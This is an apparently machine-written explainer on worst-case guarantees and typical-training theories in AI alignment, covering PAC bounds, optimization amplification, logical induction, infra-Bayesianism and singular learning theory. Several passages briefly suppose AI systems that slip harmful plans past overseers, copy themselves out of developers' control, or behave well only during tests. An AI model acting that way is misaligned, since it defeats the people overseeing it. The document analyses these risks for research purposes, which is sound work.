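# Worst-case guarantees and theories of typical training in AI alignment

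## What separates a worst-case guarantee from a description of typical training?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its theorists work towards two kinds of result. A worst-case guarantee is a statement that holds for every input, environment or adversary in a stated class. An adversary is anything that searches for cases in which a system fails, and it can be a person, a program or the system itself. A theory of typical training describes what usually results when engineers train a neural network on given data. The demand for worst-case guarantees in alignment comes largely from agent foundations, which is conceptual and mathematical work on what agents are and how their goals could be made reliable. The theories of typical training come from statistics and physics, and the two most relevant here are singular learning theory and computational mechanics.

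The same theorem can be worst-case in one respect and average-case in another, so a theory of typical training is not simply a weak guarantee that more work would make strong.

### Training, loss and behaviour elsewhere

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest networks have trillions. To set the weights, engineers collect examples and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on them. They then run gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly nudges the weights to lower the loss. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

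Statisticians describe the source of the training examples as a probability distribution over possible examples, called the training distribution. Engineers test a network on new examples from the same source to check that it has done more than memorise. Good performance on these examples is called generalisation in distribution. Anything unlike the training data is out of distribution, and a difference between a system's training data and the situations it later encounters is called a distribution shift.

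Low loss does not determine what a network does after such a shift. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) recounts the standard example, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "move right" produced the same play and the same loss, and testing on more levels of that kind could not have distinguished them. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, they found that the agent had learned to move right.

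*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for a new theory of alignment on underspecification, meaning that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but solve the task in different ways. It concludes that standard testing alone cannot give assurance about widely deployed general systems. Even if one accepts the premise, how often these differences matter depends on which cases are counted.

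### What a claim can average over

Suppose a developer claims that a system rarely fails. The claim involves at least five things that can vary, and for each one the developer might mean an average or every case.

| What varies | An average over it | A worst case over it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The error rate on fresh examples from one source | No input in a stated set causes a failure |
| Training samples | The expected error over all the datasets the source might have produced | The bound holds whichever dataset turned up |
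| Random seeds and training runs | The share of runs that end in an acceptable network | Every run ends in an acceptable network |
| Data distributions | The expected error when the source itself comes from a stated mix of sources | The bound holds for every source in a class |
| Adversaries | The expected number of failures against a stated mix of attackers | No attacker with stated powers can cause a failure |

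The row on seeds refers to the number programmers use to control the randomness in gradient descent, which starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. Changing the seed can change the kind of result. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists as an open problem why some runs memorise their data while others with the same architecture generalise. Levine describes a cleaner case, in which networks learn the multiplication table of a finite group using irreducible representations, the elementary pieces into which mathematicians break a group's symmetries. Which pieces a network uses varies with the seed. Levine poses the distribution of these outcomes as an open problem, and a theory of typical training ought to predict it.

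The usual labels hide all of this, and the oldest guarantee in learning theory shows how. Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984 laid down the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its simplest form, a learner sees *n* labelled examples from an unknown source *P* and must produce a classifier, a rule that labels new inputs 0 or 1. The learner knows only that some rule in a given class *H* gets the source right. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, state the central result this way:

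$$\inf_{\hat h_n}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbf{E}\big[\mathrm{er}(\hat h_n)\big]\ \asymp\ \min\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{vc}(H)}{n},\,1\right)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The error er is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from *P*, so it is an average over inputs. The symbol **E** averages again, over the training samples the learner might have received. The supremum then selects the source *P* with the highest average error, and the infimum selects the learning algorithm that makes this worst-case error smallest. On the right, vc(*H*) is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in *H* can label in every possible combination. The sign in the middle means "equal up to constant factors".

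A PAC bound is a worst-case guarantee about data sources but an average-case statement about inputs. For example, threshold rules on a line label everything at or above some cut-off 1 and everything below it 0. This class has VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label but no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. With a thousand examples, the expected error is therefore on the order of one in a thousand, whatever the source. But when the inputs vary continuously, the learner's cut-off will almost never land exactly on the true one, and the classifier is wrong on every input in the small interval between them. The theorem implies that an input drawn from the source is unlikely to fall in that interval, but anyone who can choose the input can still pick one there.

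Bousquet and colleagues object instead that the bound is too pessimistic to describe practice. The supremum lets the worst source change as *n* grows, while a real project keeps collecting data from one source. They study how fast the error falls for each source separately, letting the constants depend on the source. For a finite class of rules, the error falls exponentially. If ε is the smallest nonzero error of any rule in the class, the chance that some rule with nonzero error fits all *n* examples is at most |*H*|(1 − ε)ⁿ. With a thousand rules, ε of one per cent and two thousand examples, this is about two in a million. If ε is a hundred times smaller, the learner needs roughly a hundred times more data, and PAC theory allows for this by letting ε shrink as *n* grows. Bousquet and colleagues prove that across all classes with at least three rules, only three optimal rates occur: exponential,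 linear (an error proportional to 1/*n*), and arbitrarily slow.

Singular learning theory also considers one data source at a time. Its main theorem, as Levine presents it, gives the expected error of a Bayesian learner when the data come from a single fixed distribution that the model can represent exactly. The theorem averages over inputs and training samples. It uses the posterior, the probability that Bayesian learning assigns to each setting of the weights after seeing the data, instead of modeling training runs. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the learning coefficient, the theory's measure of a solution's complexity, is specific to a combination of model, true distribution and prior. The coefficient may therefore change if the source does. The same paper notes that the theory assumes independent draws from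 one unchanging source.

PAC theory and singular learning theory treat the data source differently, but both average over inputs. For safety, that similarity may matter more than the difference.

### One input in a million

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million and handles all the others perfectly. Its average error is only 0.0001 per cent. Testing it on a thousand random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. Testers would need about three million random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

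Now let people use the system a million times, with random inputs. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63,$$

or 63 per cent. At ten million uses it is 99.995 per cent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-million fault would show up a thousand times or more daily.

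An attacker who can search for an input that causes a failure needs to find it only once, and can then cause the failure on every use, however rarely that input would come up by accident. How hard the search is depends on the system and on what the attacker knows about it. But an average over inputs does not limit how badly the system can behave under attack, because the attacker does not draw inputs from the distribution behind the average. UK AISI similarly argues that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

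The average also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on particular inputs. A system that fails at random on every input with probability one in a million has the same error rate as the system above, and the same 63 per cent figure. But searching for bad inputs doesn't help an attacker against this second system, because no input is worse than any other and the attacker can only keep trying. Jones and colleagues measure where real models fall between these extremes. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They find many queries for which this probability is small but not zero, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refuses almost every time. The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk.

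Their method extrapolates from the worst queries in a small test to the worst in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of their misuse cases. The forecast is useful and concerns extremes, but it is still an average-case statement because the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers in the misuse tests do not adapt to what the model does.

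### Three research programmes

Agent foundations began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a programme with six supporting papers, on topics including decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty (how to weigh statements one has not yet proved or refuted) and reliable reasoning by agents that improve themselves. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the overview paper by Soares and Fallenstein, groups the problems into highly reliable agent designs, error tolerance and value specification. The name "agent foundations" dates from July 2016, when MIRI retitled the paper to distinguish this agenda from a second one it planned to pursue in parallel.

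The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory for more than two decades. It covers statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function, and it describes which of those settings Bayesian learning favours as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are among the researchers who have applied it to alignment. They hope to predict how training data shape a network's internal structure and, through that, its behaviour in new situations.

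James Crutchfield and colleagues developed computational mechanics within the physics of complex systems from the late 1980s. For a process that emits a stream of symbols, the theory identifies the least information about the past that an optimal predictor must keep. It is relevant to AI because a language model is a trained predictor of symbols. The theory describes the best prediction of one given process, so it too assumes a fixed source and averages over what that source emits.

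Of the three names, "agent foundations" is the most likely to mislead. Some people still use it for MIRI's original problems and the methods of logic and decision theory applied to them, while others use it for any formal work on agency and its bearing on alignment. UK AISI's agenda uses the term broadly. It calls for a framework that states what an agent should believe, want and do, with proofs that still hold after the agent learns or modifies itself. It also includes questions about collusion between AI systems and about the simplicity bias of neural networks, and the question about simplicity bias belongs as much to the theory of typical training as to MIRI's 2014 work. When the term is used this broadly, readers can't tell from the label whether a given result is a worst-case one.

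### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether good average performance is enough depends on how much harm a single error can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this distinction in a post, *low stakes alignment*, which UK AISI dates to 2021. He defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He adds an important condition, that AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from people.

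Under those conditions, distribution shift does much less harm. When inputs change, the system does badly for a while, but engineers retrain it on the new cases and the total loss stays small. Christiano formalizes this as the goal of finishing within about ρ*k*√*T* of what an aligned system would have achieved, where ρ is the most that any one decision can lose, *k* is the number of steps before retraining catches up, and *T* is the number of decisions. If ρ*k* is 1, the allowed shortfall is about 100 after ten thousand decisions and about 1,000 after a million, so the shortfall per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If instead one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and the bound does not rule out losing all of it.

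Christiano acknowledges that gradient descent provably meets a bound of this form only when the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and that the loss of a neural network is not convex. He still expects similar behaviour, on heuristic grounds. He also doesn't think low stakes guarantee safety, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

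He called the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and said he did not know quite how to formulate it. UK AISI describes high-stakes settings as those where even a single error could cause large-scale harm. Its examples are medicine, law, policy-making and automated AI research, where one mistake might let a model copy itself out of its developers' control. A system that fails once in a million inputs is nearly ideal in a low-stakes setting, because developers can find the failure and use it in the next round of training before it does much harm. In a high-stakes setting, retraining comes too late to prevent the harm. UK AISI notes that online training gives only an average-case bound, under which single errors can still occur. One of its open questions is whether developers could apply something like online training to the actions a system is considering, before it takes them.

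## Why did agent foundations want results that hold under strong optimization?

When even one failure could be unacceptable, developers need to know before they use a system that it is very unlikely to fail. Researchers in agent foundations argued that estimates of failure probability are fragile, because a probability measured on random cases no longer applies once something selects the cases. They use "optimization" for any process that searches through many options and keeps an extreme one, and "optimization pressure" for how strongly it selects. Attackers apply this pressure to a system's inputs, gradient descent applies it to the weights, and an AI system that compares thousands of plans before acting applies it to its own behaviour.

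### What selection does to small probabilities

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, set out the argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). He starts with a puzzle that involves no optimization. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has proved whether any number above 1 does the same in bases 2 to 6, but a rough count suggests that none does. Each extra base-6 digit doubles the number of candidates that use only 0s and 1s in base 6, but it also makes them longer in base 5, where only two of the five possible digits are allowed. As a result, the expected number of solutions falls by about 28 per cent per digit. Searches up to 2,000 digits have found nothing. Garrabrant advises trusting the rough count, and he would rather bet the world on it than accept a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world.

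He would reason the same way about an asteroid or a plague. He thinks this reasoning fails for AI alignment, and he explains why with random numbers. Draw one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003 per cent. (Garrabrant gives 0.006 per cent, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from 0 in either direction.) Now draw *n* numbers and keep the largest. The chance that this one exceeds 4 is

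$$1-(1-p)^n,\qquad p\approx 0.0000317.$$

With a thousand draws, the chance that at least one exceeds 4 is 3 per cent. It rises to 27 per cent with ten thousand draws and 96 per cent with a hundred thousand. With a million, the chance that none exceeds 4 is about two in a hundred trillion. Taking the best of *n* draws can multiply a small probability by at most *n*, which is the simplest case of a general bound on the effect of selection.

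The slip in the post illustrates its point. For a single draw, 0.003 and 0.006 per cent are both negligible, and few people would care which was right. Over ten thousand draws, the chances of at least one occurrence are 27 and 47 per cent respectively.

Garrabrant's other example concerns a small error in the target. Draw numbers evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, and keep the one furthest from 0.499. The top of the interval is 0.501 away and the bottom only 0.499 away, so the rule slightly favours numbers near 1. With *N* draws, it picks the largest number rather than the smallest with probability

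$$1-\tfrac12(0.998)^N.$$

With ten draws, the 0.499 rule picks the largest number 51 per cent of the time, and a rule that measures distance from 0.501 picks it 49 per cent of the time, so the two rules give almost the same mixture of results. With ten thousand draws, the 0.499 rule picks the largest number all but about one time in a billion, and the 0.501 rule picks the smallest just as reliably. Under strong selection, the same small change in the target almost always reverses the outcome.

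Garrabrant argues that under strong selection, even people who only want to be approximately right need a mathematician's precision. As a very rough approximation, he says, scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent, and mathematicians are good at telling 99.99 per cent from 100 per cent. The difference between 99.99 and 100 per cent rarely matters without selection, but it can decide the result when selection is strong.

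Both examples depend on extreme options existing. If the numbers were drawn uniformly from between −3 and 3, no number of draws would produce a 4. A reader of the post objected to the opening puzzle on similar grounds, saying that a superintelligence cannot find a number that does not exist. The argument therefore doesn't prove that every small error grows, but it does show that a low failure rate on random cases is poor evidence about what a strong search will find. Predicting that requires knowing whether bad cases exist and how hard they are to reach, and a worst-case guarantee directly addresses whether they exist.

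### The security mindset

A year earlier, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for much the same view by analogy with computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional. The professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are 2^8,000, or roughly 10^2,400, possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to find one. She adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary. If the program has no misbehaving inputs, the attacker's cleverness makes no difference.

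The phrase "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend, who was surprised that the manufacturer would post live ants to customers. Schneier was interested that it would post them to anyone whose address you wrote on the card. Yudkowsky calls this habit of imagining attacks "ordinary paranoia" and considers it easier than the other half of the skill, which is looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions.

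His example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the file, so she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. She might then encrypt that key too, and end up hiding seven keys in seven places. But an intruder who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven, because the hiding places don't fail independently. A better design stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares the results. A thief who reads the file still has no password that the system will accept, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

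Yudkowsky applies this to AI by recounting a conversation about a system that might improve itself overnight while no one was watching. The other person thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on how fast the system improves. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it. It could also use only methods its operators had approved, instead of avoiding a list of banned ones. More generally, he says, developers should never build an AI system that runs a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however sure they are that it will fail.

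He admits that this takes a lot of extra time. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional says that nobody can add robustness to a finished system. She expects building it in to lengthen a novel project by at least two years or 50 per cent, whichever is less. She also accepts that many products don't need it, and that it is sensible to fix bugs as they appear in software that handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone. Four years later, Christiano drew a similar distinction between low and high stakes.

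In the sequel, Yudkowsky also considers where effort is most useful, measuring a project's prospects in odds. If the odds against success are a million to one, a fivefold improvement brings them to 200,000 to one, and the project will still almost certainly fail. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, the same improvement in the odds raises it to about 47 per cent. Someone who thinks current methods are close to hopeless will therefore see little value in improving them slightly and will prefer to look for different foundations. This preference depends on the initial estimate, which is an assumption in the dialogue.

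### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

MIRI's 2014 agenda included the problem of logical uncertainty, which led to the programme's best-known theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how someone with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

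They replace this ideal with a market. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the reasoner announces a price ℙₙ(φ) for each share, which is its probability for φ. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process of deduction releases more and more theorems. As Levine states the condition, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make an unbounded profit. A polynomial-time trader's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Bounded risk means that its losses can never pass some fixed limit.

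Suppose that every day brings a new pair of statements that cannot both be true, and the reasoner prices each at 60 cents. A trader who recognises such pairs sells one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1, so it gains at least 20 cents a day. If this continued forever, the profit would have no limit and the reasoner would fail the test. But a reasoner that made the mistake every day for the first billion days and then stopped could still pass, because its loss on those trades, though at least $200 million, would be finite.

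The test weakens a classic argument for probability theory. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient strategy can keep winning without limit. They prove that a computable algorithm meets this requirement, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) sketches a proof of this kind in three steps:

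1. Combine all the traders into one aggregate trader, and let any trader who runs out of money go bankrupt.
2. If some trader could exploit the prices, its share of the aggregate's trades would grow without limit, while the bankruptcies would cap the losses from everyone else. The aggregate could then exploit the prices as well.
3. Set the prices so close to an equilibrium for the aggregate trader that it cannot exploit them. It follows that no single trader can.

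In his seminar slides *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016), a co-author of the paper, attributes the existence of suitable prices to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. One lesson he lists from the work is that an algorithm can satisfy a fairly arbitrary set of such conditions.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one condition. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor comes to give each statement "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent. It learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it can check the statements. It learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones, and in the limit its beliefs are logically consistent.

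The guarantee is worst-case over traders, since it covers every polynomial-time strategy with bounded risk. It does not cover traders with more computing time. It also concerns the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues can offer only poor convergence bounds. They say that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* adds that the method depends on a formal theory chosen in advance and is hard to extend beyond formal logic. The method also ignores some of the structure within logic, such as the connection between "this number has the property" and "some number has the property".

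The theorem's contribution to safety is a standard for reasoning under limited time. Developers can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular neural network meets that standard, and a reasoner with any goals could meet it.

### The best policy for the worst environment

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of decision-making motivated by a weakness in the usual theory of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. Most theorems about how well it learns assume that the true environment is on the list, an assumption called realizability. An agent in the real world cannot satisfy this assumption, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. When the assumption fails, a Bayesian agent can become confident in a false picture of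 the world.

An infra-Bayesian agent may also hold a set of possible environments to which it gives no probabilities. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each policy by the least favourable member of the set and chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{a\in\Psi(\pi)}a(f),\qquad a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

Here *f* is the reward for a whole history of events, μ is one environment's probability distribution over histories, and Ψ(π) is the set of candidates the agent considers under the policy π. At the start λ is 1 and *b* is 0, so the rule compares policies by their expected reward in the worst environment. λ and *b* matter once the agent has observed something. A Bayesian who observes an event discards the histories in which it didn't happen. An agent that plans for the worst case can't safely do that,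 as an example with two environments shows. In both, the event has an even chance of happening, and the agent must choose between actions X and Y if it does.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event does not happen | 10 | 0 |
| Reward if it happens and the agent chooses X | 0 | 4 |
| Reward if it happens and the agent chooses Y | 4 | 3 |

Before the event, a plan to choose X is worth 5 in Environment 1 and 2 in Environment 2, and a plan to choose Y is worth 7 and 1.5. X is the better plan because its worst value is 2, while Y's is 1.5. If the event happens and the agent forgets the first row, the worst value of X becomes 0 and that of Y becomes 3, so the agent switches to Y. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by moving the value of the histories that did not happen into *b*. This adds a constant of 5 in Environment 1 and 0 in Environment 2, so X remains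 the better choice.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out may change at every step. It is told only that the first machine's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. It always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does not switch even if the first machine keeps paying more, since an opponent could be making that machine look attractive. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors that assigned probability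 1 to a single environment.

A second experiment measures how much reward agents lose by being cautious. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm sometimes also causes a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compare agents by regret, the reward lost relative to an agent that knows the true world. The figures for Bayesian agents cover only those that always take the action with the highest expected value.

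| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations and far better than one whose expectations were badly wrong. But when almost all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the accurate Bayesian agent, or the loss from pulling the poorer arm 99 times.

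The guarantee covers every environment in the set, including ones that respond to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues show this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. In their version, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the open box always holds 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and their agent chose accordingly. It had nothing to learn, because it had complete information about the payoffs and the predictor.

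The guarantee covers only the environments that somebody chose to include in the set. In the experiment with the trap, the researchers had already thought of the trap and included it. If the set is too large, it may contain a world in which every policy ends in the same disaster, and then the rule ranks all policies equally. The rule also averages over chance events within each environment, which is why the agent suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs in the mostly risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds remain linear, so the gap between their agent and an informed one can keep growing in proportion to time.

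### Certainty was not the aim

In the notes to his post, Garrabrant asks for the kind of deep formal understanding that engineers have of steam engines or rockets. He rejects some critics' description of agent foundations as a demand for proof that an AI system is safe, calling certainty "an impossibly high standard". He also says that alignment needs scientists as well as mathematicians.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, takes a similar position in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). He says he uses proofs to understand how systems behave, and is not aiming for anything like provably safe artificial general intelligence. Many of his research problems concern definition and measurement, such as what exactly counts as optimization, how to measure the amount of it inside a system, and how to tell whether a trained network contains an agent. He also asks whether a powerful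 optimizer could have effects that stay inside a limited domain. He hopes for a theory that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. He works on theory before experiments because developers may get only one chance to build a powerful system safely.

Still, the caricature has some basis. Yudkowsky's security professional wants a main line of defence that is "supposed to just work and be unassailable", with weaker defences only as a backup. She isn't claiming certainty, since she also says that a good security thinker never relaxes about the argument for a system's safety. But a reader could easily conclude that anything short of a proof is worthless. Garrabrant's comparison with rockets sets a different goal, which some researchers think an empirical science of deep learning would reach sooner.

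### Does training contain an opponent?

The main objection to this way of thinking, made by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, is that ordinary training is not adversarial. When a security system blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers switch to the remaining 1 per cent, and the system soon blocks almost nothing. If a training method gives an AI system acceptable values 99 per cent of the time, Pope argues, that figure stays at 99 per cent because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the method. He accepts that users will attack a finished system and that a badly misaligned system would itself become an adversary. But he thinks the task is to avoid creating that adversary, which is not an adversarial problem.

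Pope and others also point out that neural networks differ from the programs that security experts protect. Changing one bit of a program can crash it, while a network usually still works after losing some randomly chosen weights. This is true, but it is only evidence about random damage. A network can tolerate almost every random change and still fail on an input that an attacker has searched for.

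Pope's comparison with people is harder to answer. Enough pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He argues that what matters is whether a person or an AI system seeks out such situations or avoids them. A system that wants to keep its values will help to protect them. If he is right, developers don't need a system that is safe on every possible input, but they do need training to produce the right values and some way of telling that it has.

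Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, accepts part of each position. His *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) argues that people give several different reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them, as he says he did until the day before he wrote the post. A misaligned AI system trying to get a harmful plan past its overseers will look for whatever they have missed, so blocking only some of its strategies gains them very little. Here Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right. Gradient descent, by contrast, does not seek out dangerous networks, so the risk from training depends on how common they are among its possible results. If half of the networks that training might produce were aligned, the chance of a good outcome would be one half.

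When someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched, the right reply depends on which of these reasons its author had for raising it.

| Reason for considering the worst case | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against us | An argument that no bad option exists, or that the optimizer cannot find one |
| Most of the available options are bad | A better estimate of how common the bad ones are |
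| A solution to the worst case will also cover easier cases | An argument that the worst case has no solution |
| Extra work achieves most if things turn out worse than expected | An argument that the work would achieve more elsewhere |
| Many separate failures are each unlikely but add up | Precautions against them, one at a time |

Only the first two rows give reasons to expect things to go badly. The others are about which problems to work on. Cryptographers, for instance, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in any milder situation. According to a comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the worst case is also often much easier to think about than a realistic one. To illustrate the last row, if each of 100 independent failures has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance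 that at least one occurs is about 39 per cent.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the assumption, common in arguments about optimization, that an agent generates plans, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. If such an agent's scoring has flaws, a wide enough search will find a plan that exploits them. Turner argues that an agent need not optimize against its own evaluation of plans. A parent who cares about her child may compare several schools, but she does not search for the description of a school, true or false, that would most impress her. She wants a good school for her child rather than a high score from her own judgement.

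Turner's argument removes the motive to fool the evaluation, but selection can still distort the result. In Garrabrant's examples, nobody is trying to deceive anyone, and the distortion comes only from keeping the most extreme result of many tries. He says explicitly that the problem is not confined to adversaries and that any optimization magnifies small errors. An agent that compares five plans will rarely encounter a flaw in its own judgement, but one that compares five million may well act on such a flaw unintentionally. So the strength of Turner's reply depends on how widely an agent searches and how often its judgement is badly wrong.

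Developers can also reintroduce selection when they choose among trained networks. Suppose that one training run in a thousand produces a network that behaves well only during tests, and that such networks get the highest test scores. A developer who trains one network has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one of these, but a developer who trains a thousand in the same way and keeps the highest scorer has a 63 per cent chance. A theory of typical training might estimate how often training produces such a network, but the developer would also have to know how strongly choosing by test score favours it.

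## What does singular learning theory say that training usually produces?

To estimate how often training produces a network that behaves well only during tests, a developer needs probabilities for the different networks that training could produce. Singular learning theory (SLT) gives roughly this kind of probability, but for an idealised Bayesian learner. Much of the dispute about the theory is over how far these probabilities apply to gradient descent.

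A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution φ(*w*) over every possible setting *w* of the weights. For neural networks, researchers often use an independent bell curve for each weight, because engineers usually choose starting weights in a similar way. After *n* training examples, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that the setting gave to those examples, then rescales everything to add up to 1. The loss ℓₙ(*w*) is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities given to the examples, so their product is exp(−*n*ℓₙ(*w*)). The posterior probability of a region *U* of the space of weights *W* is therefore

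$$p_n(U)=\frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(W)},\qquad Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The theory compares regions of parameter settings because even the best-fitting setting contributes little posterior probability if almost every setting around it fits badly.

### Many weights, one function

In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, explains the word "singular" by contrast with the "regular" models of ordinary statistics. In a regular model, no two parameter settings give the same model.

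Neural networks break this condition in many ways. A very small network might multiply its input *x* by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, giving *abx*. Weights of 2 and 3 give 6*x*, and so do 6 and 1. In a larger network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output.

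*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes why the usual theory of regular models fails for neural networks. As data accumulate, a regular model's posterior settles into a bell curve around the best setting of its parameters. The width of the curve comes from inverting the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to each parameter. A neural network's matrix has no inverse, because some changes to the weights don't affect the predictions. The best settings form curves and surfaces that may cross one another. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always zero, the best settings form the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which cross at the origin.

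Watanabe's learning coefficient λ measures how fast the region of low-loss parameter settings shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. For a small tolerance ε, the prior probability of nearby settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ. For example, if a model has one parameter *w* and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*², the settings between −√ε and √ε are within tolerance, so λ is ½, and a tolerance a hundred times tighter leaves a tenth of them. If the excess loss is *w*⁴ instead, λ is ¼ and the same tightening leaves almost a third.

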